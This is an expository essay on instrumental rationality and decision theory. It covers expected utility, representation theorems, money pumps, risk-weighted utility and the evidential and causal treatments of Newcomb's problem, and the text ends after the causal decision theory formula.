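# Instrumental rationality as an optimal function from beliefs, preferences and options to actions

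## Rationality as a function from beliefs, preferences and options to actions

A person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). This definition doesn't restrict the ends, so it covers both a nurse who double-checks a dosage and a burglar who finds out which houses are empty. Philosophers disagree about whether practical rationality involves anything more, but few deny that it includes this. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, is the usual way to make the idea precise.

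Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays form the core of the discussion site LessWrong, gave a popular version in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009). He divided rationality into epistemic rationality, "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality, "systematically achieving your values". He also called the second kind "winning", and in a slogan from the same year he equated rationality with "systematized winning". A person's values include everything she cares about, including other people, so winning need not come at anyone's expense.

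Yudkowsky also wrote that decision theory is "equally applicable regardless of what one's goals and available options are", just as the same laws of probability govern a guess about where one's bookcase stands and a guess about how many hairs Julius Caesar had. If he is right, anyone can put their own beliefs, goals and options into the same rule and get back the action to take.

### The function and its inputs

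In symbols, the rule is a function:

f(P, U, A) = a

P stands for the agent's credences, her degrees of belief written as probabilities between 0 and 1. U stands for her utilities, numbers representing how strongly she prefers each possible outcome. A is the set of options, the actions that count as available to her in this decision, and a is the option to choose. P, U and A together make up a decision problem, and a choice function is any rule that takes a decision problem and returns an option.

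The LessWrong primer *Decision Theories* describes a decision theory in much the same way, as an algorithm that takes knowledge and goals and returns an action or plan. One of its examples is a chess program, which takes the state of the board and returns a move. The goal of winning is written into the code rather than supplied as an input, so a parent who wanted to lose convincingly to a child would need a different program. With U as a separate input, the same rule works for a player who wants to win and one who wants to lose.

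So far f is only a shape. The standard way to fill it in is by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter, starts from a table with a row for each action and a column for each state of the world, a state being some condition outside the agent's control that affects how things turn out. Each action then has the expected utility

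EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that a produces in s. The function returns the option for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is about to go for a long walk and thinks the chance of rain is 30%. She dislikes carrying an umbrella but dislikes getting wet more. Her utility is 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for staying dry with one and 0 for getting wet.

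| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should leave it. A change in any of the three inputs can change what she should do. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, leaving the umbrella drops to 4 and she should take it. If the chance stays at 30% but she has the only copy of a manuscript in her bag, so a soaking is worth −20, leaving the umbrella drops to 1 and she should take it, although she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. If she remembers a light raincoat that would give her 8 in any weather, she should wear that.

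The raincoat also illustrates dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. The raincoat dominates the umbrella, 8 against 5 in both columns, so she can rule out the umbrella without any view about the weather. In an example from *Decision Theories*, someone would most enjoy going to the zoo with a friend but would rather be at the zoo alone than at home, so she should go whatever the friend decides. This reasoning is safe as long as her choice has no bearing on which state obtains. It becomes controversial in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box or left it empty based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

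### Winning and luck

Suppose a tenant bets her $1,000 rent on a single number at roulette. The wheel has 37 pockets and a hit pays 35 to 1, so the bet returns about $973 on average, and she may lose her flat if the number doesn't come up. Even if it does, she chose badly by any ordinary measure of what she cared about. Conversely, the walker who leaves her umbrella at home will get wet on about three such days in ten, but her choice is as good on those days as on the others.

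The standard therefore has to be the success an agent can expect given her own information. Yudkowsky already suggests this with the word "systematically". If it rains on 30% of a hundred walks, always leaving the umbrella at home averages 7 a walk, while always taking it averages 5. But expected success becomes actual success only to the extent that the agent's credences are accurate, which is one reason Yudkowsky treats epistemic and instrumental rationality together.

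Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reach nearly the same standard from engineering in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. They define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. For every sequence of perceptions it might have, a rational agent should "select an action that is expected to maximize its performance ...", given those perceptions and its built-in knowledge. The performance measure corresponds to U, and the built-in knowledge and perceptions together correspond to P. Russell and Norvig's "agent function" takes only perceptions as input, because a designer has already set the goal. The function f instead takes a goal, some initial beliefs and a list of actions, and returns a whole agent function, which gives an action for each thing the agent might perceive.

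Russell and Norvig illustrate the role of luck with a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner crushes him. He was not irrational to cross. They write that rationality maximises expected performance, while perfection maximises actual performance and would require knowing the future. Ignorance does not always excuse a choice, though. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has no evidence of the approaching truck, but she is irrational because she could have looked first, which had a higher expected utility.

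An agent also cannot do well by this standard just by raising its expectations. Russell and Norvig define the performance measure over states of the environment because an agent that scored itself by its own opinion could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Self-delusion does not help under f either. Suppose the tenant could take a pill that made her certain of winning at roulette. She has to judge the pill by the credences she has before she takes it, and by those credences, taking it would almost certainly lead to a loss.

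The function f takes its inputs as given. If the tenant is convinced, for no good reason, that her number will come up, f returns the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

Philosophers mark this limit by distinguishing whether an agent's attitudes and actions cohere with one another from what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. She is coherent if she intends to mix the drink, though on some views she has no reason to. When f is given her own credences, it tests only for coherence.

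### Objections to the slogan

Some of the resistance to "rationality is winning" has come from LessWrong itself. In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, Raemon agrees that rationalists should win but denies that rationality is the study of winning, since people can sometimes win by copying the neighbours and working hard. Raemon would reserve the word "rationality" for the study and practice of "cognitive algorithms" that lead to better beliefs and decisions. How well people's lives go is a slow, noisy signal of whether training in these algorithms works, because circumstances mostly swamp its effect. One commenter, a trader, objected that copying the neighbours is rational where it works best, and that working out whom to copy is a large part of the skill.

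The trader and Raemon are mostly talking about different things. The trader's point is about the output of f. Copying is an option like any other, so f returns it if it has the highest expected utility. Raemon's point is about a discipline and whether it is worth spending years on. Raemon more or less concedes the trader's point, allowing that the rational move is the one that resulted in a win given the agent's starting resources and knowledge. This definition is slightly too generous because, read literally, it counts the roulette winner's bet as rational. Changing "resulted in" to "could be expected to result in" would fix this.

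The argument resumed in July 2025 in the thread *Why is LW not about winning*. The opening post complained that the site taught reasoning but neglected how people get things done. For example, someone who cares about a research problem might achieve more by bringing in ten other people than by spending three years on a doctorate. Raemon answered that groups which focus on winning tend to end up seeking power and thinking badly. That may well be true, but it would only show that thinking about winning all the time is a policy with poor expected results, which doesn't affect the definition of rationality.

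Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, make a more serious objection. They argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about which beliefs and decisions are rational. Without substantive assumptions, they say, any precise reading of "winning" either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or replaces the agent's own ends with some other objective. Narrowing the range requires principles whose appeal does not rest on performance, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. This seems right about P at least. Expected success is always calculated from someone's credences, so it cannot also be the standard for choosing those credences. The objection is less of a threat to f as a conditional claim about what to do *given* credences, utilities and options. It is harder to say whether performance can decide between rival versions of f.

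### Two senses of "regardless of goals"

Yudkowsky claims that decision theory applies whatever one's goals are, meaning that everybody uses the same function f with her own U. Thoma makes the same claim when she describes instrumental rationality as taking the appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". This is easily confused with the claim that, given the credences and options, some action a is the right choice whatever U is, which neither of them is making.

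The second reading is false in nearly every case. If one person has utility function U and another has −U, their preferences are exactly opposed. The option with the highest expected utility for one has the lowest for the other, so an action can be best for both only if all the options tie. For them to tie under every U, they would all have to lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and the choice between them would make no difference.

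Smaller changes of goal can also change which behaviour is rational. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. If it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no other behaviour has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every move, the same machine is irrational, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. If it is scored instead by the amount of dirt it picks up, the best plan is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again.

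Dominance can identify the best action without the probabilities P, but it still requires preferences. The raincoat beats the umbrella at any chance of rain, but only for someone who likes raincoats. Some actions, such as saving money or checking the forecast, help with a great many goals, though not with all of them.

Defenders of the first reading have to accept that a function neutral between goals can select disastrous actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. Given his desire and belief, the function selects pressing that button. If some ends are irrational in themselves, then according to Thoma, expected utility theory is at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality.

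### What a well-defined function needs

A choice function is well-defined if its inputs are fully specified and it returns a definite answer for every admissible input. To be well-defined, f must meet the following demands, the last of which applies only if f is meant to guide anyone.

1. **Specified inputs.** Thoma considers living on a boat for a year. She gives the boat a 50% chance of being seaworthy and assigns 200 to a year aboard without storm damage, 20 to a year with it and 100 to staying at home, so the boat wins by 110 to 100. She then points out that the table is "hopelessly underspecified", because it leaves out, among other things, whether she will have enough money. Suppose the 200 silently assumed that she would, and that a year aboard with money worries is worth only 140. If money is as likely to be short as not, the 200 should have been 170, and the boat loses by 95 to 100.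 There is a similar gap in P, which might mean the credences the agent actually has or the ones her evidence supports. The two can give different answers for the same person on the same morning.

2. **An answer that exists.** Suppose someone may name any whole number and will get that many days of good life, each day adding one unit of utility. Every number is worse than the next one up, so no option has the highest expected utility, and f has nothing to return.

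3. **A policy on ties.** If the walker puts the chance of rain at exactly 50%, taking the umbrella and leaving it both come to 5. Either f returns a set of options, any of which is permissible, or it needs a further rule for picking one. The usual instruction, to choose the best act or one of the best, takes the first course.

4. **A standard of "optimal" that is not circular.** If the optimal action is whatever a rational agent would do, and a rational agent is one that acts optimally, the function has no content. Yudkowsky warned against a close relative of this mistake: someone who wins an argument by defining "rational" to fit her preferred answer only raises the question of why anyone should pay attention to the definition. Expected utility breaks the circle in cases like the umbrella, where everybody agrees how to work it out. In Newcomb's problem they do not agree, and there "choose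 whatever wins" cannot settle the matter until someone has said how to count the winnings.

5. **Computability.** Yudkowsky conceded that the full mathematics is intractable for most real problems, and that no one can actually calculate it and obey. This is no objection to f as a standard for judging actions after the fact. Thoma separates that normative use of the theory from its action-guiding use, and notes that an action can be rational by the first even if the agent never calculated anything. A theory could even be right as a standard and bad as a guide, if most people work out their expected utilities poorly and would do better with a simple rule of thumb.

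## Preferences: what utility measures and why its expectation should be maximised

Whether the walker should take an umbrella depended on her utilities of 10, 5 and 0, but where such numbers come from is still unexplained. If she knows only that she likes staying dry without an umbrella best and getting wet least, 10, 8 and 0 fit her ranking just as well. At a 30% chance of rain, though, leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility with the first set (7 against 5), while taking it does with the second (8 against 7). Numbers that record only a ranking are called ordinal utilities, and averaging them is meaningless.

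Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got more than a ranking out of preferences by asking about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind which option she gets. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so the utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Likewise, the walker's utility of 5 for staying dry under an umbrella means that she finds it as good as a coin toss between staying dry without one and getting soaked.

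The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would describe the same traveller's preferences equally well. So an outcome with utility 10 is not "twice as good" as one with utility 5, and utilities can't be compared between people. Two travellers could have the same preferences over every lottery even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option.

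### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday method assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions on preferences under which this assumption is true:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
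3. *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. *Independence.* She likes B at least as much as A exactly when she likes a lottery that gives B with probability p, and otherwise C, at least as much as one that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C. This holds for any C and any p above 0.

Continuity implies that no outcome is too bad to risk if the chance is small enough. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Thoma illustrates Independence with someone who prefers a game with a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer to one with a 20% chance of a pint. Hearing that they may not get to play at all tonight should not change that preference.

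The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that she ranks lotteries by

EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(xₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that L gives outcome xₖ. The function is unique apart from its zero and unit.

The proof that the axioms yield a utility function goes roughly like this. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By Continuity, every other outcome is as good as some lottery over those two, and its utility is defined as the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By Independence, replacing each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent doesn't change how much the agent likes the whole. The result is a lottery over only the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ pₖ · u(xₖ). Since the agent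 prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, she ranks lotteries by that sum. To the walker, for example, a 60% chance of staying dry under an umbrella with a 40% chance of a soaking is as good as a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst.

### Savage's extension

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries the probabilities are given, but the walker has to judge them from the look of the sky. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive credences and utilities together from preferences. If someone would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails, and doesn't otherwise care how it lands, she must think heads more likely. Savage generalised this to all acts, treating an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world.

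The first of Savage's six axioms combines Completeness and Transitivity. The second, the sure-thing principle, corresponds to Independence and requires the agent to ignore any states in which the two acts she is comparing lead to the same outcome. The third requires that her ranking of outcomes not depend on the state in which they occur, and the fourth that the size of a prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. The fifth requires that she not be indifferent between everything. The sixth requires that the states can be divided so finely that attaching a terrible outcome to one small part of them never reverses a strict preference. If her preferences satisfy all six, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function U that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that she ranks acts by the sum Σ P(s) · U(a, s), which is the formula used earlier to specify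 f.

The theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including, in Thoma's example, an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which needs no such acts, but Bolker's theorem constrains the agent's probabilities less. Two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely can fit the same preferences.

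Each of these results shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is some function whose expectation the agent maximises. The results leave open whether that function measures anything and whether anyone ought to satisfy the conditions.

### Two readings of utility

On what Thoma calls the constructivist reading, utilities are just a convenient record of preferences. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximises expected utility whenever she acts on her preferences, while someone whose preferences violate them has no utility function to maximise. The instruction to maximise expected utility therefore amounts to advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms.

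This advice can still expose inconsistent preferences. Suppose the walker is indifferent between the umbrella and the coin toss, thinks the chance of rain is 30%, and still prefers to take the umbrella. Working out expected utilities would show that her preferences are inconsistent. She could make them consistent either by leaving the umbrella at home or by changing her mind about the coin toss, and the axioms don't favour either. On this reading, her preferences among actions help determine U, so f does not take her from her ends to her actions.

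Some economists identify preferences with choices. The preferences they find can then depend a good deal on how the question is asked. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. Later the students named the salary at which a job with 5 days of holiday would be as good as the first job. Most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the longer holiday. Kim concludes that people often construct preferences for the problem in front of them, and that instrumental rationality demands coherence only within a single decision problem. If so, there may be no single U to infer from a person's choices, though this is not a problem for someone who thinks the students simply made a mistake.

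The alternative is a realist reading, on which utility measures something in the agent's mind, usually the strength of her desires. This makes f real advice, since she might desire one thing more strongly than another and still choose badly. But the theorems no longer show that the advice is right. Suppose her desires for three outcomes have strengths 0, 40 and 100, and she can take either the 40 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of the 100 and the 0. The gamble has the higher expected strength, 50 against 40. But suppose she maximises the expected *square root* of strength. She then takes the 40, because its square root is about 6.3 and the gamble's expected square root is 5. Her preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because they maximise the expectation of some function, but that function is the square root of the strength of her desires, not the strength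 itself.

The philosopher Lara Buchak makes the general point, in a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, that maximising the expectation of some utility function does not guarantee that you maximise the expectation of your own. In *Representation theorems and the foundations of decision theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) likewise argue that representation theorems can neither define credences and utilities nor justify maximising expected utility.

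A realist therefore needs another argument for averaging. An old one is that the average result of a gamble approaches its expected value over many repetitions, but this offers little to someone who faces the choice only once. Thoma reports a newer argument from Richard Pettigrew. If utility captures everything an agent cares about, she should go by her best estimate of how much utility an act will bring. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's implies that this best estimate is the expectation, because other weighted sums are less accurate whatever happens. The argument is weakest in claiming that she should go by her best estimate, since two acts with the same best estimate can differ in how widely their results are spread, and an agent may care about that too.

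### Money pumps

Constructivists need to explain why anyone should obey the axioms, and realists also want an explanation. The best-known argument is the money pump. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that such arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory. The simplest is aimed at an agent who violates Transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

She starts with A. A seller offers C in exchange, and she accepts because she prefers C. The seller then offers B for C, and she accepts again. Finally, the seller offers A in exchange for B and a small fee. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so she pays and ends up with A again but less money. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, such an argument must show that she would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decision problem she faced.

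This last condition is a problem for the simple version. If the agent knows that all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last trade, so taking B at the second stage means ending up with A minus the fee. She prefers C to that, so she will keep C. So she trades A for C at the first stage and stops there, having paid nothing.

A more persistent seller can defeat this reasoning. In a version devised by Wlodek Rabinowicz and retold in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014), the seller repeats any offer the agent turns down, so refusing does not secure what she has. In the last of three rounds, she will accept whatever trade is offered. If she holds C in the second round, accepting B leads to A minus the fee, while refusing leads to B, because the seller will offer it again. She prefers A minus the fee to B, so she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept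 in the first round, and she ends up paying for the A she began with.

A weakness of backward reasoning is that it assumes the agent would still trust her future rationality at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem with a pump in which the move that backward reasoning recommends always ends the game immediately.

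But all these pumps assume that what is rational at a given point does not depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, calls this premise decision-tree separability. Someone who rejects it can keep her cyclic preferences and never pay a fee, by resolving at the start to trade A for C and then decline every other trade. When the seller offers B for the last time, she will refuse, although she prefers B to C and would have accepted the same offer from a stranger.

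Defenders of the premise find such resolve hard to understand, since her choice can't change the trades she has already made. That has some force, but cyclic preferences are not always as silly as the example suggests. Thoma discusses a case of Warren Quinn's in which a person wears a device that gives her an electric current. Every week she can receive $10,000 for permanently turning it up by one setting. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week the money seems worth it. After a thousand weeks she is in agony and would give up her whole fortune to be back at zero. Each preference makes sense on its own, but she seems to need a stopping point that she will stick to.

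### Risk-weighted utility

Independence is more controversial than Transitivity, because many sensible people violate it. The economist Maurice Allais pointed this out in 1953 with two choices between lotteries, each with 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: C | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| First choice: D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
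| Second choice: G | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice: H | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer D to C and G to H, but no assignment of utilities lets both preferences maximise expected utility. With u($0) set at 0, preferring D requires that 0.11 · u($1 million) be greater than 0.10 · u($5 million), and preferring G requires the reverse. The two choices differ only in the prize for tickets 1–89. Within each choice, that prize is the same whichever option one picks, so Independence and the sure-thing principle both require ignoring it.

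The fact that people choose this way proves little by itself. Ahmed remarks in a review of *Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between Savage's theory and actual practice may not matter for a normative theory. Buchak claims, in that book and in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), that these people reason well and that expected utility theory leaves out part of instrumental rationality. On her view, agents have to consider how much they want each outcome and how likely it is, and also decide how far to trade a good worst case for the chance of something better.

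*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) starts from a different way to calculate expected utility. The calculation begins with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the chance of getting it. A job at a risky start-up might have utility 1 if the firm fails (20%), 4 if it does moderately well (50%), 6 if it does very well (29%) and 7 if it does amazingly (1%). Its expected utility is then 1 for certain, plus an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of 2 more and a 1% chance of 1 more. The total is 4.01, slightly more than the utility of a dull but stable job worth 4.

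Buchak's rule applies a risk function r to those chances. With outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and pᵢ the probability of getting xᵢ or better,

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never decreases. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to gains she might miss, and the start-up drops to 3.10.

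The difference between the two rules is clearer in a choice between a 50% chance of 100 units of utility, with 0 otherwise, and a certain 40. The gamble's expected utility is 50, so an expected utility maximiser takes it. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, so Buchak's agent takes the 40.

The agent who maximised expected square roots made the same choice from similar numbers, but she obeyed Independence and so could not have had Allais's preferences. Buchak's agent can have them if, for example, u($1 million) = 1, u($5 million) = 2 and r(p) = p². Then C is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 and D is worth 1, while G is worth 0.02 and H is worth 0.0121, so she prefers D to C and G to H.

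There is also evidence that the curve of the utility function cannot explain all the risk aversion that economists attribute to it. Thoma cites a result of Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about an expected utility maximiser for whom each extra dollar is worth less than the last. If she turns down an even bet to lose $10 or win $11 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down any even bet that risks $100, however large the prize.

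Buchak also has a representation theorem. She derives a unique P, a unique r, and a u that is unique apart from its zero and unit, all from axioms weaker than Savage's. Since both rules have representation theorems, the choice between them depends on which axioms are right. If Buchak's are, f needs r as a fourth input. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends her theory.

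Orthodox theorists reply mainly with cases in which the agent learns something before she chooses. Suppose she faces Allais's first choice but will first hear whether the winning ticket is above 89. If it is, she has to choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. With the utilities and risk function above, the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she takes it. But beforehand she preferred D, the plan of taking the sure million. She would therefore give up something to commit herself to D in advance or to avoid free information, which an expected utility maximiser never needs to do.

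According to Thoma, Edward McClennen turned this into a general argument. Given some technical assumptions, expected utility theory follows from three principles: an agent should make a sequence of choices as she would if she had to settle on a complete plan at the start, she should treat the rest of a decision tree as a new tree, and she should not make plans she can foresee she won't carry out. Buchak argues that an agent can reasonably give up at least one of the first two. Mark Machina objects that the second principle is so close to Independence that it begs the question.

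John Broome defends orthodoxy more directly. He argues that if rationality is instrumental, all our reasons for an act must come from what it would be like to have done it in each possible state. This seems to leave no room for caring about how outcomes are spread across states, though Buchak would say that the spread is what a person has to settle before she can pursue her ends at all. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak also reports an objection from Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg that money is itself a gamble over the things it might buy. They argue that, once this is taken into account, it is hard to derive Allais's preferences from Buchak's rule.

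### Preferences, desires and stability

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, questions this whole style of defence, arguing that it switches between two standards of instrumental rationality. By the first, an agent should satisfy her preferences over whole outcomes or gambles. This standard makes it obvious that she should choose what she prefers, but Thoma argues that the money pump then fails, because the agent who went round the cycle followed her preferences at every step.

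The second standard is her more basic desires for simpler things, such as having money or avoiding pain. By this standard she clearly went wrong, because she wanted the money and lost it for nothing. But since her preferences only sum up those desires, it is no longer clear that she must always act on her preferences. She could refuse the last trade even though she prefers to make it, or change her preferences for an afternoon, and keep her cyclic preferences the rest of the time. Thoma makes a parallel argument about the sure-thing principle.

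Such manoeuvres do have a drawback for an agent who wants her choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. Thoma concludes that the orthodox requirements apply to such an agent and that instrumental rationality is less restrictive for everyone else.

An orthodox theorist could answer that almost everybody has reason to want stability, since it is hard to make plans or keep agreements without it. David Velleman's argument that expected utility maximisers are more intelligible to themselves and to others supports this answer. This is a reasonable claim about most people, but it does not make the requirements universal. If Thoma is right, f is not quite the same function for all goals, because whether an agent has to satisfy the axioms depends on whether she wants stability.

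### Redescribing the outcomes

Every argument so far has relied on an assumption about when two outcomes count as the same. Buchak's handbook chapter discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and the cycle disappears.

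Redescribing outcomes can also remove apparent violations of Independence. In a case of Machina's that Thoma describes, someone prefers a trip to Venice to a film about Venice, and the film to being bored at home. Yet when she has a 99% chance of winning the trip, she would rather be bored at home than watch the film if she loses. Watching the film after losing would bring bitter disappointment, which makes it a different outcome, so her preferences don't violate Independence. Broome has suggested treating Allais's preferences similarly, by counting "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as worse than plain nothing. Michael Weber argues that this treatment fails.

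Anyone can remove an apparent inconsistency in their preferences by distinguishing outcomes more finely. The victim of the money pump can say that A-instead-of-B and A-instead-of-C are different outcomes, so her preferences contain no cycle. If any difference makes two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choices violates the axioms, and the advice to be consistent rules nothing out. Very fine distinctions also fit badly with Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. If one outcome is "drinking lemonade in hot weather", the agent must have preferences about an impossible act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold.

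Broome's limit is that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This clears Maurice of inconsistency if it is reasonable to care about cowardice, but it clears the pumped trader only if she can give a reason why it should matter which alternative she turned down. James Dreier and Philip Pettit propose limits that depend only on the agent. For Dreier, outcomes differ if the agent actually has a preference between them, and for Pettit, if they differ in some property she wants or wants to avoid.

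Dreier's limit is hard to combine with the view that preferences are choices. Nobody could choose between staying at home when the alternative is Rome and staying at home when the alternative is the mountains, so no behaviour could reveal which Maurice prefers. Broome's limit avoids that difficulty but, as Broome recognises, it goes against the spirit of David Hume's view that reason does not judge our ends. Before anyone can write down Maurice's U, someone has to judge whether it is reasonable for him to care about seeming a coward.

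## Beliefs: three ways to connect an act with its outcomes

The expected utility formula, Σ P(s) · U(a, s), worked for the walker because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Many acts do have a bearing on the states that matter, and then it is less clear which probabilities to use. Even an agent with perfectly clear preferences may therefore not know what to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it. If he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, studying is also wasted effort, so he concludes that he shouldn't study. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him, studying costs him 1, and he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 30% chance if he doesn't. If he uses a single probability p of passing for both acts, studying comes to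 10p − 1 and not studying to 10p, so he stays in bed. If he uses a separate probability for each act, studying comes to 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and not studying to 3. The second calculation is obviously the right one, so the formula should be

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) · U(a, s)

where P(s if a) is the probability of state s on the supposition that the agent does a. According to Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, most decision theories fit this pattern and differ over what probabilities an agent should have under such a supposition.

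The student can ignore that disagreement, because studying is both evidence that he will pass and a cause of his passing. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all this, and for simplicity her utilities equal the dollar amounts.

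| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an option by how good the news of one's choosing it would be. It reads "s if a" as an ordinary conditional probability, P(s | a), which is P(s and a) divided by P(a):

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

If the agent learned that she was going to take only the opaque box, she would be 99% confident that it was full. If she learned that she was going to take both boxes, she would be 99% confident that the opaque box was empty. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

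Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an option by what it can be expected to cause. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing P(s | a) with the probability of a counterfactual conditional, "if she were to do a, s would obtain". This runs into trouble with chancy acts. It may be false that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it, and equally false that it would land tails, so the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to 1. Lewis's own version avoids the problem by moving causal beliefs into the states. His states are "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. Since she can't affect which of these hypotheses is true, the original formula works again:

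CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(a, K)

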